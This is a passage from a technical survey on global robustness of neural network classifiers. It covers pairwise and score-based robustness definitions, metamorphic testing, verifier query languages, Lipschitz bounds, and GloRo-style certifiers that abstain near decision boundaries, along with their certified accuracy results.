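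The constant-in-the-ball version has the same problem as the plain definition. Gourdeau and colleagues note that if the balls around the data points form one connected region, the risk can't be zero unless the correct class is the same everywhere. Suppose the inputs are lists of zeros and ones, and the correct class is whether the number of ones is odd or even. Changing any one entry changes the correct class, so even a perfect classifier has a risk of 1, the worst possible. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) adds that a constant classifier has a lower risk, 1/2, if all lists are equally likely.

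Both groups of researchers prefer the exact-in-the-ball version for their theory, and under it a perfect classifier always has zero risk. The version's drawback is that it requires knowing the correct class of inputs outside the labelled sample. A classifier that is rarely wrong can also have a high risk under this version. Diochnos and colleagues consider lists of n zeros and ones, all equally likely. They calculate that if a classifier is wrong on 1% of these inputs, changing about 1.17√n entries is enough to turn half of all inputs into ones it misclassifies. For lists of 10,000 entries, that is 117 changes.

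The definitions coincide if the classifier is right on the original inputs and the correct class never changes within ε of them. The second condition also makes violating pairs useful without labels. If two inputs should have the same class but the classifier gives them different ones, at least one prediction is wrong, though the pair doesn't show which. If the correct class changes between the two inputs, both predictions may be right. In the line example, 0.1 and −0.1 form a violating pair at ε = 0.2, but neither prediction is wrong if the task is to detect positive numbers.

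### Testing with related inputs

Software testers often lack correct answers too, and call this the oracle problem. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) traces a common remedy, metamorphic testing, to a proposal that T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu made in 1998. The tester doesn't specify the right output for an input, only how the outputs should be related when the inputs are. *Gimitest* (2026), which presents a testing tool for reinforcement learning, gives the general form of such a relation for a program P:

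for all x, x′: rᵢ(x, x′) implies rₒ(P(x), P(x′))

The plain pairwise definition is a relation of this kind, with "at most ε apart" as the input relation rᵢ and "same class" as the output relation rₒ. A test draws an input, changes it slightly, runs the classifier on both versions and compares the predictions. For text, where distance is harder to define, *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of replacing a word with a synonym, which shouldn't change the predicted sentiment. Nobody has to label the test cases, so a computer can generate them in very large numbers.

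*Gimitest* describes metamorphic relations as necessary but not sufficient for correctness. The relation "same class for close inputs" isn't sufficient, because a classifier that gives every input the same class satisfies it even if many of its answers are wrong. It often isn't necessary either. If the correct class changes anywhere in a connected domain, some close inputs belong to different classes, so even a perfect classifier fails some of these tests. A tester should therefore look at the two inputs before calling a failure a bug.

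Christakis and colleagues built a testing tool for properties over any number of runs. In its language, Nomos, a user writes a condition on the inputs, code that runs the model, and a condition on the outputs. Checking that a bank's model refuses a loan to anyone without an income takes one run, while checking that it still refuses a rejected applicant whose income then falls takes two, one for each income. A test case for a k-safety property consists of k inputs. Christakis and colleagues tested a 20-safety property on a simulated lunar lander with some randomness in its engines, comparing ten games from one starting position with ten from an easier one.

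The tool found violations in all eight models tested. One network, which predicted whether offenders would reoffend, broke 7 of its 12 properties, and the tool collected 960 distinct failing cases. For MNIST, the only property was that if the network classifies a blurred digit correctly, it must also classify the sharp original correctly. Checking this requires two runs and a known label, and the tool found about 22 failures. These results show that comparing related inputs exposes many faults, but the counts don't measure how common the faults are, because the counts depend on how long the tool searches and where its inputs come from.

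### Monitoring a classifier in use

A run-time monitor checks a system while it is working. If the monitor has access only to the current input and output, the one-output proof applies and it can never raise a justified alarm. To detect a violation, it must either query the classifier again on a nearby input or store earlier inputs and outputs for comparison.

Clarkson and Schneider describe an observer of the first kind, which watches one run to check a trace property. To check a hyperproperty, it may also reset the system and start new runs, recording what it observes in each. For a classifier, this means running the network again on a slightly changed copy of the input, which adds computation each time. When the classifier in the line example receives 0.05, a copy shifted to −0.05 gets a different class and reveals a violation at ε = 0.2, while a copy shifted to 0.15 reveals nothing.

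A monitor can store earlier inputs and compare each new one with them, as in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*. This requires no extra runs of the classifier, but the monitor must search its records for close inputs, and it finds only the pairs that users happen to send.

For the plain definition on a connected domain, the monitor would need to store only the first class it saw. It would raise an alarm when a different class appeared, because that proves that a violating pair exists. The alarm would be correct but useless, since almost every working classifier would trigger it. If the definition permits abstention, the monitor has to find two close inputs with different classes, which is harder but gives the operator a specific pair to examine.

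### Stating the requirement for a verifier

A verifier can only prove properties that users can express in its input language. The standard language is VNN-LIB, which the annual competition for verifiers uses. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) explains that the first version assumed one network with one input and one output. To compare two runs, users first had to merge two copies of the network into one file. The verifier then couldn't reuse results from one copy for the other, and the file it checked was different from the one in use.

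Version 2.0 permits several network declarations in one query, and the keyword "equal-to" marks two of them as the same network. Roy and colleagues name global robustness as a use for it. After a line that gives the version, a query for the line example at ε = 0.2 could look like this:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X float32 [1])
  (declare-output Y float32 [2]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
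  (declare-input U float32 [1])
  (declare-output V float32 [2]))
(assert (<= (- X[0] U[0]) 0.2))
(assert (<= (- U[0] X[0]) 0.2))
(assert (> Y[0] Y[1]))
(assert (< V[0] V[1]))
```

The first two assertions keep the inputs X and U within 0.2 of each other, and the last two require class A for X and class B for U, so the query describes a violation. A verifier either returns values for X and U, such as 0.1 and −0.05, or reports that none exist, which would prove robustness. With more classes, the last two lines become a list of alternatives, one for each way the classes can differ. The language includes multiplication, so a user can also express the L2 distance. It has no exponential function, so a condition on softmax confidence requires a network file that includes the softmax.

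Boetius and Leue had already avoided the need for a new language by attaching two small networks to the one under test. The first takes an input x and an offset with entries between −ε and ε, and returns x and the shifted input, clipped to the domain. Two copies of the tested network process these inputs. The second small network turns their outputs into a number that is negative exactly when the outputs violate the requirement. This makes the 2-safety property an ordinary safety property of a larger network, which some existing verifiers can handle.

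CAISAR, an open-source platform (Alberti, Bobot et al., 2025, *The CAISAR Platform*), automates this kind of merging. Users write requirements in a richer language, and CAISAR builds a combined network and passes it to existing verifiers. One formula in the paper applies the same network to two inputs, so the language can state a requirement over two runs, although the paper gives no example of global robustness. Alberti and colleagues also tested a related requirement, that the outputs of two networks with five inputs differ by at most 0.125 over the whole domain. CAISAR could express this requirement, but every verifier timed out.

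## Limiting the change in scores instead of the class

A network's scores usually vary continuously, even where the predicted class jumps. A limit on how far the scores move can therefore hold right across a decision boundary. Katz and colleagues proposed such a limit at the end of the paper that introduced Reluplex. It is the property that MathWorks calls global stability, stated for each score separately. A network with scores s₁, …, sₙ satisfies it for a given ε and η if

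for all x and x′ in the domain: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε implies |sᵢ(x) − sᵢ(x′)| ≤ η for every class i

*Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gives two reasons for preferring to limit the change in scores rather than use local robustness. First, one pair of numbers, the distance between inputs and the allowed change in scores, covers the whole domain, so nobody has to choose a suitable radius for each input. Second, two close inputs on either side of a boundary only need similar scores, not the same class. The paper measures distance in L∞.

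Non-constant classifiers can satisfy this definition. The walk that ruled them out under the plain pairwise definition still exists, but the score can now change by up to η at each step, and so by up to kη over k steps. In the line example, three steps of 0.2 lead from 0.5 to −0.1, and the score of class A falls by 0.6, the most that η = 0.2 allows over three steps.

Later work often states the condition for one output at a time, on a box-shaped domain that gives each input entry a lower and an upper limit. Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, and Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, both use this form for the j-th output:

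for all x and x′ in the box: ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε implies |sⱼ(x) − sⱼ(x′)| ≤ η

Each output can have its own η, and the largest of them satisfies the original definition. Katz and colleagues, like Wang, Huang and Zhu, write δ for the input distance and ε for the output change, while Fukuda and colleagues swap the two symbols.

Wang, Huang and Zhu fix ε and look for the smallest η that works. Their example network has two inputs between −1 and 1:

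h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 0.5x₂), h₂ = ReLU(−0.5x₁ + x₂), output = ReLU(h₁ − h₂)

For ε = 0.1, the smallest η that holds for all inputs is 0.2. Where all three units are on, the output equals 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, so raising x₁ by 0.1 and lowering x₂ by 0.1 increases the output by 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.2. Around the input (0, 0), the output changes by at most 0.125, so checking only there would give an η that is too small.

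Reluplex could prove the global condition only for networks with a few dozen units, so Katz and colleagues recommended a local version for now, which fixes x and keeps the same limit on the scores. They tested it on one of the aircraft networks at five inputs, with ε = 0.018. At three inputs, every score changed by less than 0.01. At a fourth, at least one score changed by 0.02 or more, but none changed by as much as 0.03. Any η that holds for that network's whole domain must therefore be at least 0.02.

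### One distance or all distances

A score s has Lipschitz constant K if

|s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ K‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′ in the domain

For inputs at most ε apart, the right-hand side is at most Kε. A Lipschitz constant K therefore gives η = Kε for every ε, while the (ε, η) condition fixes a single ε.

The output of the small network above has Lipschitz constant K = 2, so at ε = 0.1 the bound Kε is 0.2, which is the smallest η that works. The bound can be loose at larger distances. At ε = 2, any two inputs in the box count as close and Kε is 4, but η = 1.25 is enough because the output ranges only from 0 to 1.25.

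At distances smaller than ε, the (ε, η) condition is weaker than the Lipschitz condition. The score x from the line example and the score 0.05·sin(1000x) both satisfy the (ε, η) condition with ε = η = 0.1. But between two inputs 0.001 apart, the first score changes by 0.001, while the second, whose Lipschitz constant is 50, can change by 0.048.

Applying the Lipschitz condition only to pairs at most ε apart does not weaken it globally, whatever ε is, as Wurm (2024) notes in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*. The line between two distant inputs can be divided into steps no longer than ε. Each step changes the score by at most K times its length, so the whole line changes it by at most K times the total distance. The equivalence fails around a single fixed input. Wurm's example is a function that equals x when x is rational and 0 otherwise. Its value at x differs from its value at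 0 by at most |x|, yet it is discontinuous everywhere except at 0.

Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, also rank the Lipschitz condition as the stronger one, and add that some models satisfy the (ε, η) condition but no Lipschitz condition. That is true of functions that jump, but not of the ReLU networks they tested. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that every feed-forward network made of standard layers, except attention layers, has some Lipschitz constant. A useful bound on it is hard to find, since simple estimates tend to be much too large. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) relaxes the Lipschitz condition differently, requiring it only with high probability for randomly drawn close pairs.

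The predicted class of a non-constant classifier can't be Lipschitz, so when Brau and colleagues call a classifier Lipschitz, they mean its scores are Lipschitz.

### Stable scores can go with unstable classes

In the line example, moving from 0.05 to −0.05 changes the score of class A by only 0.1, but the prediction changes from A to B. The classifier satisfies the score condition with ε = η = 0.1 and still has a violating pair under the plain definition.

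A classifier's scores can also change a lot while its predicted class stays the same. A classifier with scores (100|x| + 1, 0) predicts A for every input, so it satisfies the plain definition for every ε. But A's score rises from 101 at x = 1 to 111 at x = 1.1, so with ε = 0.1, η must be at least 10.

A small η means little unless the scale of the scores is known. Dividing both scores in the line example by 1,000 changes no predictions, so the violating pairs stay the same, but the necessary η falls from 0.1 to 0.0001. Applying the condition to softmax values, which lie between 0 and 1, doesn't remove the problem, because the rescaled classifier's softmax values are close to 50% on all inputs of ordinary size and so barely change either.

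Casadio and colleagues give the example of an ambiguous handwritten digit that a network labels 7 with 51% confidence. A small change to the image that lowers this confidence to 49% can flip the class, while one that raises it to 91% does not. They consider the second change the real fault, since a little noise shouldn't raise a network's confidence so much. Definitions based on class and on scores can disagree even on images with high confidence, contrary to what Casadio and colleagues say, because a drop from 95% to 60% is a large change in score that keeps the class.

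Their experiments show how much the two requirements can differ. They trained small networks on pictures of clothing and German traffic signs, adding a penalty for breaking either the (ε, η) condition or the Lipschitz condition around the training images. A verifier then examined the L∞ ball of radius 0.1 around test images. Scores could range from −100 to 100 and counted as stable if they changed by at most 10.

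| Training | Clothing: stable scores | Clothing: correct class throughout | Signs: stable scores | Signs: correct class throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| (ε, η) penalty | 65.8% | 2.0% | 24.0% | 3.0% |
| Lipschitz penalty | 100.0% | 34.0% | 97.0% | 4.5% |

With the Lipschitz penalty, almost every traffic sign had stable scores, but the network kept the correct class around fewer than one in twenty. Casadio and colleagues take the last row as evidence that training for a stronger condition makes a weaker one easier to verify. But the advantage may come from the tighter limit rather than the form of the condition, because the Lipschitz penalty used K = 10, which permits a change of only 10 × 0.1 = 1 at the edge of the ball, while the other penalty permits 10. No network satisfied the Lipschitz condition itself around any image.

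### When a score limit guarantees the class

A limit on the scores does guarantee the class at inputs where the winning score is far enough ahead. Suppose that every score changes by at most η within distance ε, and that class a wins at x. Take any other class b and any x′ within ε of x. In the worst case a's score falls by η and b's rises by η, so

sₐ(x′) − s_b(x′) ≥ sₐ(x) − s_b(x) − 2η

If the gap between the top two scores at x is greater than 2η, the right-hand side is positive for every b, and x′ also gets class a. For example, the scores (2, 1, 0) have a gap of 1. With η = 0.4, the first score stays at or above 1.6 and the others stay at or below 1.4. With η = 0.6, the first score could fall to 1.4 while the second rose to 1.6.

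Rescaling the scores no longer matters, because it changes the gap and η by the same factor. But the rule can be stricter than necessary. At ε = 0.1, it guarantees the class in the line example only when |x| is greater than 0.2, although the class is safe whenever |x| is greater than 0.1. This is because the rule allows for changes in both scores, while B's score is constant. If we rewrite the scores as (x/2, −x/2), the gap, the classes and the softmax confidences stay the same, but η halves to 0.05 and the rule gives the exact threshold. Limiting the change in the gap instead avoids this dependence on how the scores are written.

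For softmax values, the rule becomes a confidence threshold. If the highest value is p, the others add up to 1 − p, so the gap is at least 2p − 1, which exceeds 2η when p > 1/2 + η. In the line example with ε = 0.1, the softmax values change by at most 0.025, so every prediction with confidence above 52.5% is safe. The classifier reaches that confidence at |x| ≈ 0.1001, almost exactly where the class becomes safe.

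By the same reasoning, a Lipschitz constant K gives each input its own safe radius. Setting η = Kε and solving for ε shows that the class can't change within any distance smaller than gap/(2K). Brau and colleagues state this as a theorem for several distances. The radius is gap/(2K) in L∞ and gap/(√2·K) in L2, where K limits the straight-line movement of the whole list of scores. The L2 divisor is smaller because two scores can't both move by the full amount. For the scores (2, 1, 0) and K = 1, the radius is 0.5 in L∞ and about 0.71 in L2. Once K is known, computing the radius takes one run of the network.

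If the scores are continuous, no such rule can cover the inputs closest to a decision boundary, because the gap there falls below 2η for any fixed η > 0.

### Quantities and labels

Many networks in control systems don't produce labels. Wang, Huang and Zhu study a simulated car that follows another car. A network estimates the distance to the car ahead from camera images, and a controller uses that estimate to set the speed. An engineer needs to know how wrong the estimate can be. Verifying each image as it arrives can't show that no collision will happen in the next three seconds, because the future images are unknown. A global η is available in advance and has the same unit as the other errors, so the engineer can add it to them.

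According to Wang, Huang and Zhu's 2023 summary of that work, the controller keeps the car safe if the distance estimate is off by no more than 0.14. Changing each pixel value by at most 2/255 changes the estimate by at most 0.0568, and the network's largest error on unchanged images in the data set is 0.0730. The total is 0.1298, within the limit. The 0.0568 bound is proven for all images in the domain, but the network's error could be larger than 0.0730 on an unfamiliar image, which could break the guarantee. In simulation, the total error stayed within 0.14 when attacks changed pixels by up to 2/255. It exceeded the limit at 5/255, and the car reached unsafe states at 10/255.

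Fukuda and colleagues justify the score-based definition similarly, arguing that a cruise controller shouldn't react drastically differently to similar surroundings. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) also limits the change in a controller's output, but only around the training inputs because of the verifier's limitations.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen argue that, for classifiers, the same definition fails to capture what people want, which is an unchanged class. Izza and Marques-Silva object that two inputs can receive different classes even when their scores differ only slightly, and they call conditions on output values "uninteresting" for tasks such as image classification.

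The objection is right about η alone. Wang, Huang and Zhu also showed that, for one output of a digit classifier with 1,416 hidden units, the smallest η at ε = 2/255 lies between 0.347 and 0.578. These bounds don't show whether any digit changes class. If all ten scores changed by at most 0.578, the gap rule would guarantee the class of every image with a gap above 1.156, but someone would still have to count those images. "Uninteresting" is therefore too strong, since a score limit combined with a gap does give a guarantee about classes, though often a cautious one.

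Casadio and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They consider stable scores desirable across all realistic inputs, but think requiring the class to stay the same makes sense only in regions without a decision boundary. If applied globally, their argument is an objection to the plain pairwise definition, but not to definitions that exempt inputs near the boundary.

This dispute is part of a wider disagreement over definitions found by the 2024 survey by Wang and colleagues. The survey lists the score-based version, a definition with abstention, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's confidence bound for each class, statistics of local robustness radii over many test inputs, and an approach that divides the input space into regions. It calls for further work on a precise definition. A single definition seems unlikely to suit both a distance estimator and a digit classifier, because a small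 error in a distance may be harmless while a digit is either right or wrong. Until usage settles, anyone who calls a network "globally robust" needs to state the condition it satisfies, the measure of distance and the values of ε and η.

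## Allowing the classifier to abstain near a boundary

A limit on the scores guarantees the class only where the top score is far enough ahead, so inputs close to a decision boundary get no guarantee. Leino and colleagues have the classifier decline to answer there. They give it an extra answer, ⊥, and call a classifier F globally robust at ε if

for all x and x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε implies F(x) = F(x′), or F(x) = ⊥, or F(x′) = ⊥

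The requirement that Boetius and Leue check has the same form. Two inputs now violate it if they are at most ε apart and get different classes, neither of which is ⊥. Inputs with different classes other than ⊥ must therefore be more than ε apart, so where the regions of two classes face each other, the classifier must abstain on a strip at least ε wide between them.

The strip lets non-constant classifiers satisfy the definition. A walk from a cat to a truck in steps of at most ε can't cross the strip without landing in it at least once. The definition permits steps from "cat" to ⊥ and from ⊥ to "truck", so the two ends of the walk no longer need the same label.

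### From scores to abstention

Leino and colleagues call their construction a GloRo Net, for "globally robust". It starts from a network with a known Lipschitz bound Kᵢ for each score and a chosen radius r. For an input x, it works as follows:

1. Run the network once to get the scores y₁, …, yₙ, and let j be the class with the highest score.
2. Compute a score for abstention: y⊥ = max over i ≠ j of yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)r.
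3. Answer j if yⱼ is greater than y⊥. Otherwise answer ⊥.

Within distance r of x, a rival's score can rise by at most Kᵢr while the winner's falls by at most Kⱼr. Step 2 adds both amounts to each rival's score and keeps the largest total. If every score has the same bound K, this is the earlier rule that the gap must exceed 2η, with η = Kr. With unequal bounds, the largest total may not come from the runner-up. Take the scores (2, 1, 0) at r = 0.4, with K = 1 for the first two and K = 5 for the third. The runner-up's total is 1 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.8, but the third score's total is 0 + 6 × 0.4 = 2.4, which exceeds the winning score of 2, so the network abstains.

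Leino and colleagues prove two theorems about this construction. One says that if the GloRo Net answers j at x, the original network predicts j everywhere within r of x. To see why, take any x′ in that ball and any rival i. Writing s for the scores at x′,

sⱼ ≥ yⱼ − Kⱼr > yᵢ + Kᵢr ≥ sᵢ

The outer inequalities are the Lipschitz bounds, and the middle one rearranges yⱼ > y⊥. So j still has the highest score at x′.

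The other theorem is that a GloRo Net built with r = ε/2 is globally robust at ε. Suppose x and x′ are at most ε apart and the GloRo Net assigns them the classes a and b, neither of which is ⊥. Their midpoint m is at most ε/2 from each, so it is in the ball of radius ε/2 around x and in the one around x′. By the theorem just proved, the original network predicts a everywhere in the first ball and b everywhere in the second, so it predicts both at m. It can predict only one class at m, so a = b.

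The GloRo Net may abstain at m, so this proof can't be repeated at twice the distance, unlike the midpoint proof for the plain pairwise definition.

In the line example, the score of class A has K = 1 and the constant score of class B has K = 0. For ε = 1.5, the radius is 0.75. When x is positive, y⊥ is 0.75, so the classifier answers A only if x exceeds 0.75. When x is negative, y⊥ is x + 0.75, so the classifier answers B only if x is below −0.75.

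| Input x | Top score | y⊥ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −0.25 | B |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.75 | ⊥ |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | ⊥ |
| 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.75 | A |
| 3 | 3 | 0.75 | A |

The classifier abstains for |x| up to 0.75, a strip 1.5 wide. With a smaller radius, the regions where it answers A and B would be too close together. For example, with r = 0.7 it would answer A at 0.71 and B at −0.71, which are only 1.42 apart.

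As with the gap rule, bounding each score separately makes the result depend on how the scores are written. Adding 5x to both scores in the line example changes no class, but the classifier then abstains for |x| up to 8.25. Leino and colleagues therefore also give a version that replaces Kᵢ + Kⱼ with a Lipschitz bound on the difference between the two scores. That difference is still x, so the classifier again abstains only for |x| up to 0.75. Both theorems hold for this version, which is the one later certifiers use.

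### One output can certify a whole ball

The check uses the scores and the Lipschitz bounds but not the input. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) built a certifier that does this in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*. It takes a list of scores, a radius and the precomputed bounds. A positive answer holds for every input that could have produced those scores, so a single run of the network determines the class of infinitely many inputs.

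This is consistent with the proof that a single output can never reveal a violation, because the check shows that there is no violation. The check also relies on information beyond that output, namely a Lipschitz bound that holds for all pairs of inputs and is proved in advance from the network's weights.

An input can fail the check even when no nearby input gets a different prediction. For example, a classifier with scores (|x| + 0.05, 0) predicts A for every input, so it has no violating pairs. With K = 1 for the first score and r = 0.75, it still abstains whenever |x| is at most 0.7.

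In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) consider an attacker who alters an input by at most r before a deployed network receives it. If the network answers, the original input lies in the certified ball, so the network would have given it the same class. The check doesn't require the original input or any way to detect an attack. But if the network would misclassify the original, it also misclassifies the altered input.

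### Bounding a network's Lipschitz constant

Leino and colleagues bound the Lipschitz constant one layer at a time, using the L2 distance. Multiplying by a weight matrix increases the distance between two inputs by at most a factor of the matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which it lengthens any vector. Adding a bias leaves the distance unchanged, and ReLU never increases it, because |ReLU(a) − ReLU(b)| ≤ |a − b|. The product of the spectral norms is therefore a Lipschitz bound for the whole network.

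The product can be much larger than the true constant. As a ReLU network, the line example computes its score as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). The first layer turns x into (x, −x), which stretches distances by √2, and the output weights (1, −1) also have norm √2, so the product is 2, while the true constant is 1. The product is too large because it covers the case where both units are on at once, which never happens. With this bound and ε = 1.5, the classifier would abstain for |x| up to 1.5, twice as far as necessary. Each further layer can multiply the excess. Leino and colleagues found the product even looser for the L∞ distance, and most work on these networks uses L2.

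The norms have to be computed iteratively. The usual power method multiplies a starting vector repeatedly by the matrix and its transpose and measures how much the matrix stretches the result. For a matrix that doubles the first coordinate and keeps the second, starting from (1, 1), the estimates are 1.58, 1.96 and 1.997, which approach the true norm of 2 from below. Stopping early therefore gives a bound that is too small and certificates that overstate robustness. Tobler and colleagues instead use Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. It repeatedly replaces the matrix M with MᵀM, which squares the norm each time. It then takes the square root of the sum of squared entries and undoes the earlier squaring with further square roots. For the same matrix, the estimates are 2.24, 2.03 and 2.001, all of which are safe to use because they are above the true norm.

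Mistakes in these calculations matter because a system relies on the certificate without checking it. Tobler and colleagues found errors in the code that Leino and colleagues had published. In one test, they took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next, which leaves the predictions essentially unchanged. The code then computed tiny Lipschitz constants and reported that the network was both correct and robust on 98.42% of test images at radius 1.58. Attacks produced adversarial examples for 8,682 of the certified images. Another bug made the code certify any output whose scores were all equal, at any radius.

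These errors seem to have mattered little for networks trained as intended. Tobler and colleagues wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks a program against its specification, and compared it with the original code on an MNIST network trained with the GloRo method. At radius 0.3, theirs certified 95.74% of the test images and the original code certified 95.76%.

Their certifier computes with exact fractions, but the network it certifies still rounds. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for false certificates caused by this rounding. He found them for all three networks he tried, at radii of about two millionths or less, but found none for ordinary test images at the usual radii. He then added very large constants to one layer of the MNIST network and cancelled them in the next. This hardly changes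 the network in exact arithmetic, and its accuracy fell by less than 0.1 points, but the large numbers magnified the rounding errors. At radius 0.3, the search refuted 24 of 9,549 certificates. His remedy adds a proven limit on the rounding error to the gap that the scores must exceed. It loses few certificates on most of his networks and still takes milliseconds per input.

### Training the network to answer

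An ordinary network with this check attached would abstain almost everywhere, because its Lipschitz bound is very large. Leino and colleagues trained networks whose bounds were several orders of magnitude smaller than those of ordinary networks.

Leino and colleagues' training method treats ⊥ as one more class that is never the right label, so ordinary training penalises the network whenever it abstains on a training image. The network can avoid the penalty by widening the gap between its scores or by lowering its Lipschitz bound, but not by just rescaling the scores. The researchers got better results from a variant that uses a weighted sum of the usual penalty for errors and a penalty on the difference between the network's output with and without ⊥.

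Brau and colleagues describe later methods that refine training. One adjusts the required gap to the rival class that is close, and another reduces the reward for widening a gap that is already large enough.

Researchers have also built layers from orthogonal matrices. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects its input without stretching it, so its spectral norm is exactly 1. A network built from such matrices and suitable activation functions has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, however many layers it has. Because each matrix preserves distances exactly, multiplying the layers' norms also overestimates the network's Lipschitz constant by much less. Some methods use a penalty to make the weights approximately orthogonal. Others compute an orthogonal matrix from unconstrained parameters at every training step, which is exact but slow. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) updates the matrices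 within the set of orthogonal matrices, so they stay orthogonal apart from small numerical errors, which it corrects periodically.

### Is one bound enough for the whole domain?

A global Lipschitz constant K must be large enough for the steepest part of the network. A local constant covers only the ball around one input, so it can be much smaller and allow more inputs to be certified, but it must be recomputed for every input.

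Suppose a two-class network's local Lipschitz constants certify every input in a finite set S at radius r. Leino and colleagues prove that another function classifies S in the same way and has a global Lipschitz constant that certifies every input in S at the same radius.

The proof begins with the midpoint again. If two inputs in S have different classes, they are more than 2r apart, since otherwise their midpoint would have to have both classes. Now give every possible input the class of its nearest member of S, as Yang and colleagues do. This creates a new boundary halfway between members with different classes. Let the score g(x) be the distance from x to that boundary, with a plus sign on one side and a minus sign on the other. Moving x by some amount changes this distance by at most that amount, so g has Lipschitz constant 1. Every point on the boundary is equally far from two members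 of S with different classes, and no other member is closer. Those two are more than 2r apart, so each is more than r from the point. Every member of S is therefore more than r from the boundary, its score exceeds r in size, and the global constant certifies it. (The printed proof quotes the distance between the two members as at least r, which would be too little, but the lemma it cites gives the 2r that the argument needs.)

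For the inputs −1, 0.5 and 3 in the line example, this gives g(x) = x + 0.25. This function certifies all three inputs at any radius below 0.75, the limit found earlier for a boundary at −0.25.

The theorem shows that a suitable function exists, but Leino and colleagues acknowledge that training may not find it, and their measurements suggest that it doesn't quite. The ideal function has equal local and global constants. On their CIFAR-10 network, the local constants found around test images averaged 3.7, while a search showed that the true global constant was at least 11.0. The layer-by-layer bound on the global constant was 15.8. They estimate that a bound of 11.0 would have raised the share of images both certified and correctly classified from 58% to about 64%.

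The piecewise linearity of ReLU networks is another obstacle. Their boundaries consist of flat pieces, but the points at a fixed distance from a corner between two pieces form a curve. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) shows that a Lipschitz check on such a network produces a certified frontier made only of flat pieces, so in general it can't match the true frontier, though more units allow a closer approximation. Mangal and colleagues conclude that a network needs more capacity to be easy to certify than to be robust, but they still consider the existence of the ideal function a reason for optimism.

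### Results since 2021

Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network both classifies correctly and certifies, so abstaining counts as a failure. When a network is evaluated at a stated radius r, inputs with different answers are more than 2r apart.

In 2021, Leino and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 62.8% on MNIST at an L2 radius of 1.58, a smaller change than turning three pixels from black to white. The best earlier figure in their main comparison was 47.9%. At radius 0.3, they reached 95.7%. On CIFAR-10, certifying the 10,000 test images took 0.4 seconds with their network and about 42 minutes with one of the earlier methods. This speed largely removes the objection that checking each input on arrival takes too long.

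Since then, most progress has come from larger networks with tighter bounds. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023) introduced LiResNet and gave the first deterministic certificates on ImageNet. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) followed with BRONet. LipNeXt, which has up to two billion parameters, has the best results so far. The table gives certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.141, with the accuracy before certification in brackets. None of these networks was trained on artificially generated images.

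| Network | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| GloRo Net (2021) | 58.4% (77.0%) | not reported |
| LiResNet (2023) | 69.8% (81.0%) | 35.0% (45.6%) |
| BRONet (2025) | 70.6% (81.6%) | 37.6% (49.3%) |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 73.2% (85.0%) | 41.2% (57.0%) |

A larger LipNeXt trained with added generated images reached 81.7% on CIFAR-10. The best LipNeXt reached 22.4% on ImageNet at radius 1, compared with 14.2% for LiResNet.

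These radii are small. Spread evenly over the 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 distance of 36/255 changes each entry by about 0.0025, which is less than the smallest step between pixel values in an ordinary digital image. Certified accuracy also falls quickly as the radius grows. The LipNeXt network with 73.2% at 36/255 has 58.8% at twice that radius and 43.3% at three times. Attention layers remain an obstacle. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer, the attention-based network behind most large language models, certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

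The gap between the two accuracies in the table comes from images that the network would have classified correctly but abstains on. For the 2021 CIFAR-10 network, these make up 18.6% of the test set. An attack within the radius cut the accuracy from 77.0% to 69.2%, so at least 7.8% of the images were correctly classified but not robust, and abstaining on them was justified. For the other 10.8%, no one knows whether the prediction was not robust or the bound was too loose.

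### The price of abstaining

A classifier that always outputs ⊥ satisfies the definition for every ε. Leino and colleagues accept this and aim for accuracy as well as robustness. Ideally, the classifier would abstain only on inputs that never occur in practice. The definition can't capture this condition, so a claim of global robustness in this sense gives a user little information unless it comes with the abstention rate and the inputs used to measure it.

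Certified accuracy gives such a figure for a test set. Mangal and colleagues prove that no attacker who changes inputs by at most r can push the accuracy below the certified accuracy. Their theorem assumes that the attacker starts from inputs drawn from the same distribution and that the correct class never changes within r of them. It applies to the certified accuracy over the whole distribution, which a test set only estimates.

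The abstention rate can change when the distribution of inputs changes. Suppose the inputs in the line example are spread evenly from −10 to 10. With ε = 1.5, the classifier abstains on 7.5% of them. If a new sensor delivers only values between −0.5 and 0.5, the classifier abstains on all of them but is still globally robust. For deliberate changes, *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) similarly distinguishes robustness figures measured in advance, which hold only while the inputs keep the same distribution, from certificates computed for each input as it arrives, which remain valid. An attacker who can't obtain a wrong class may still be able to make the classifier abstain so often that it becomes useless.

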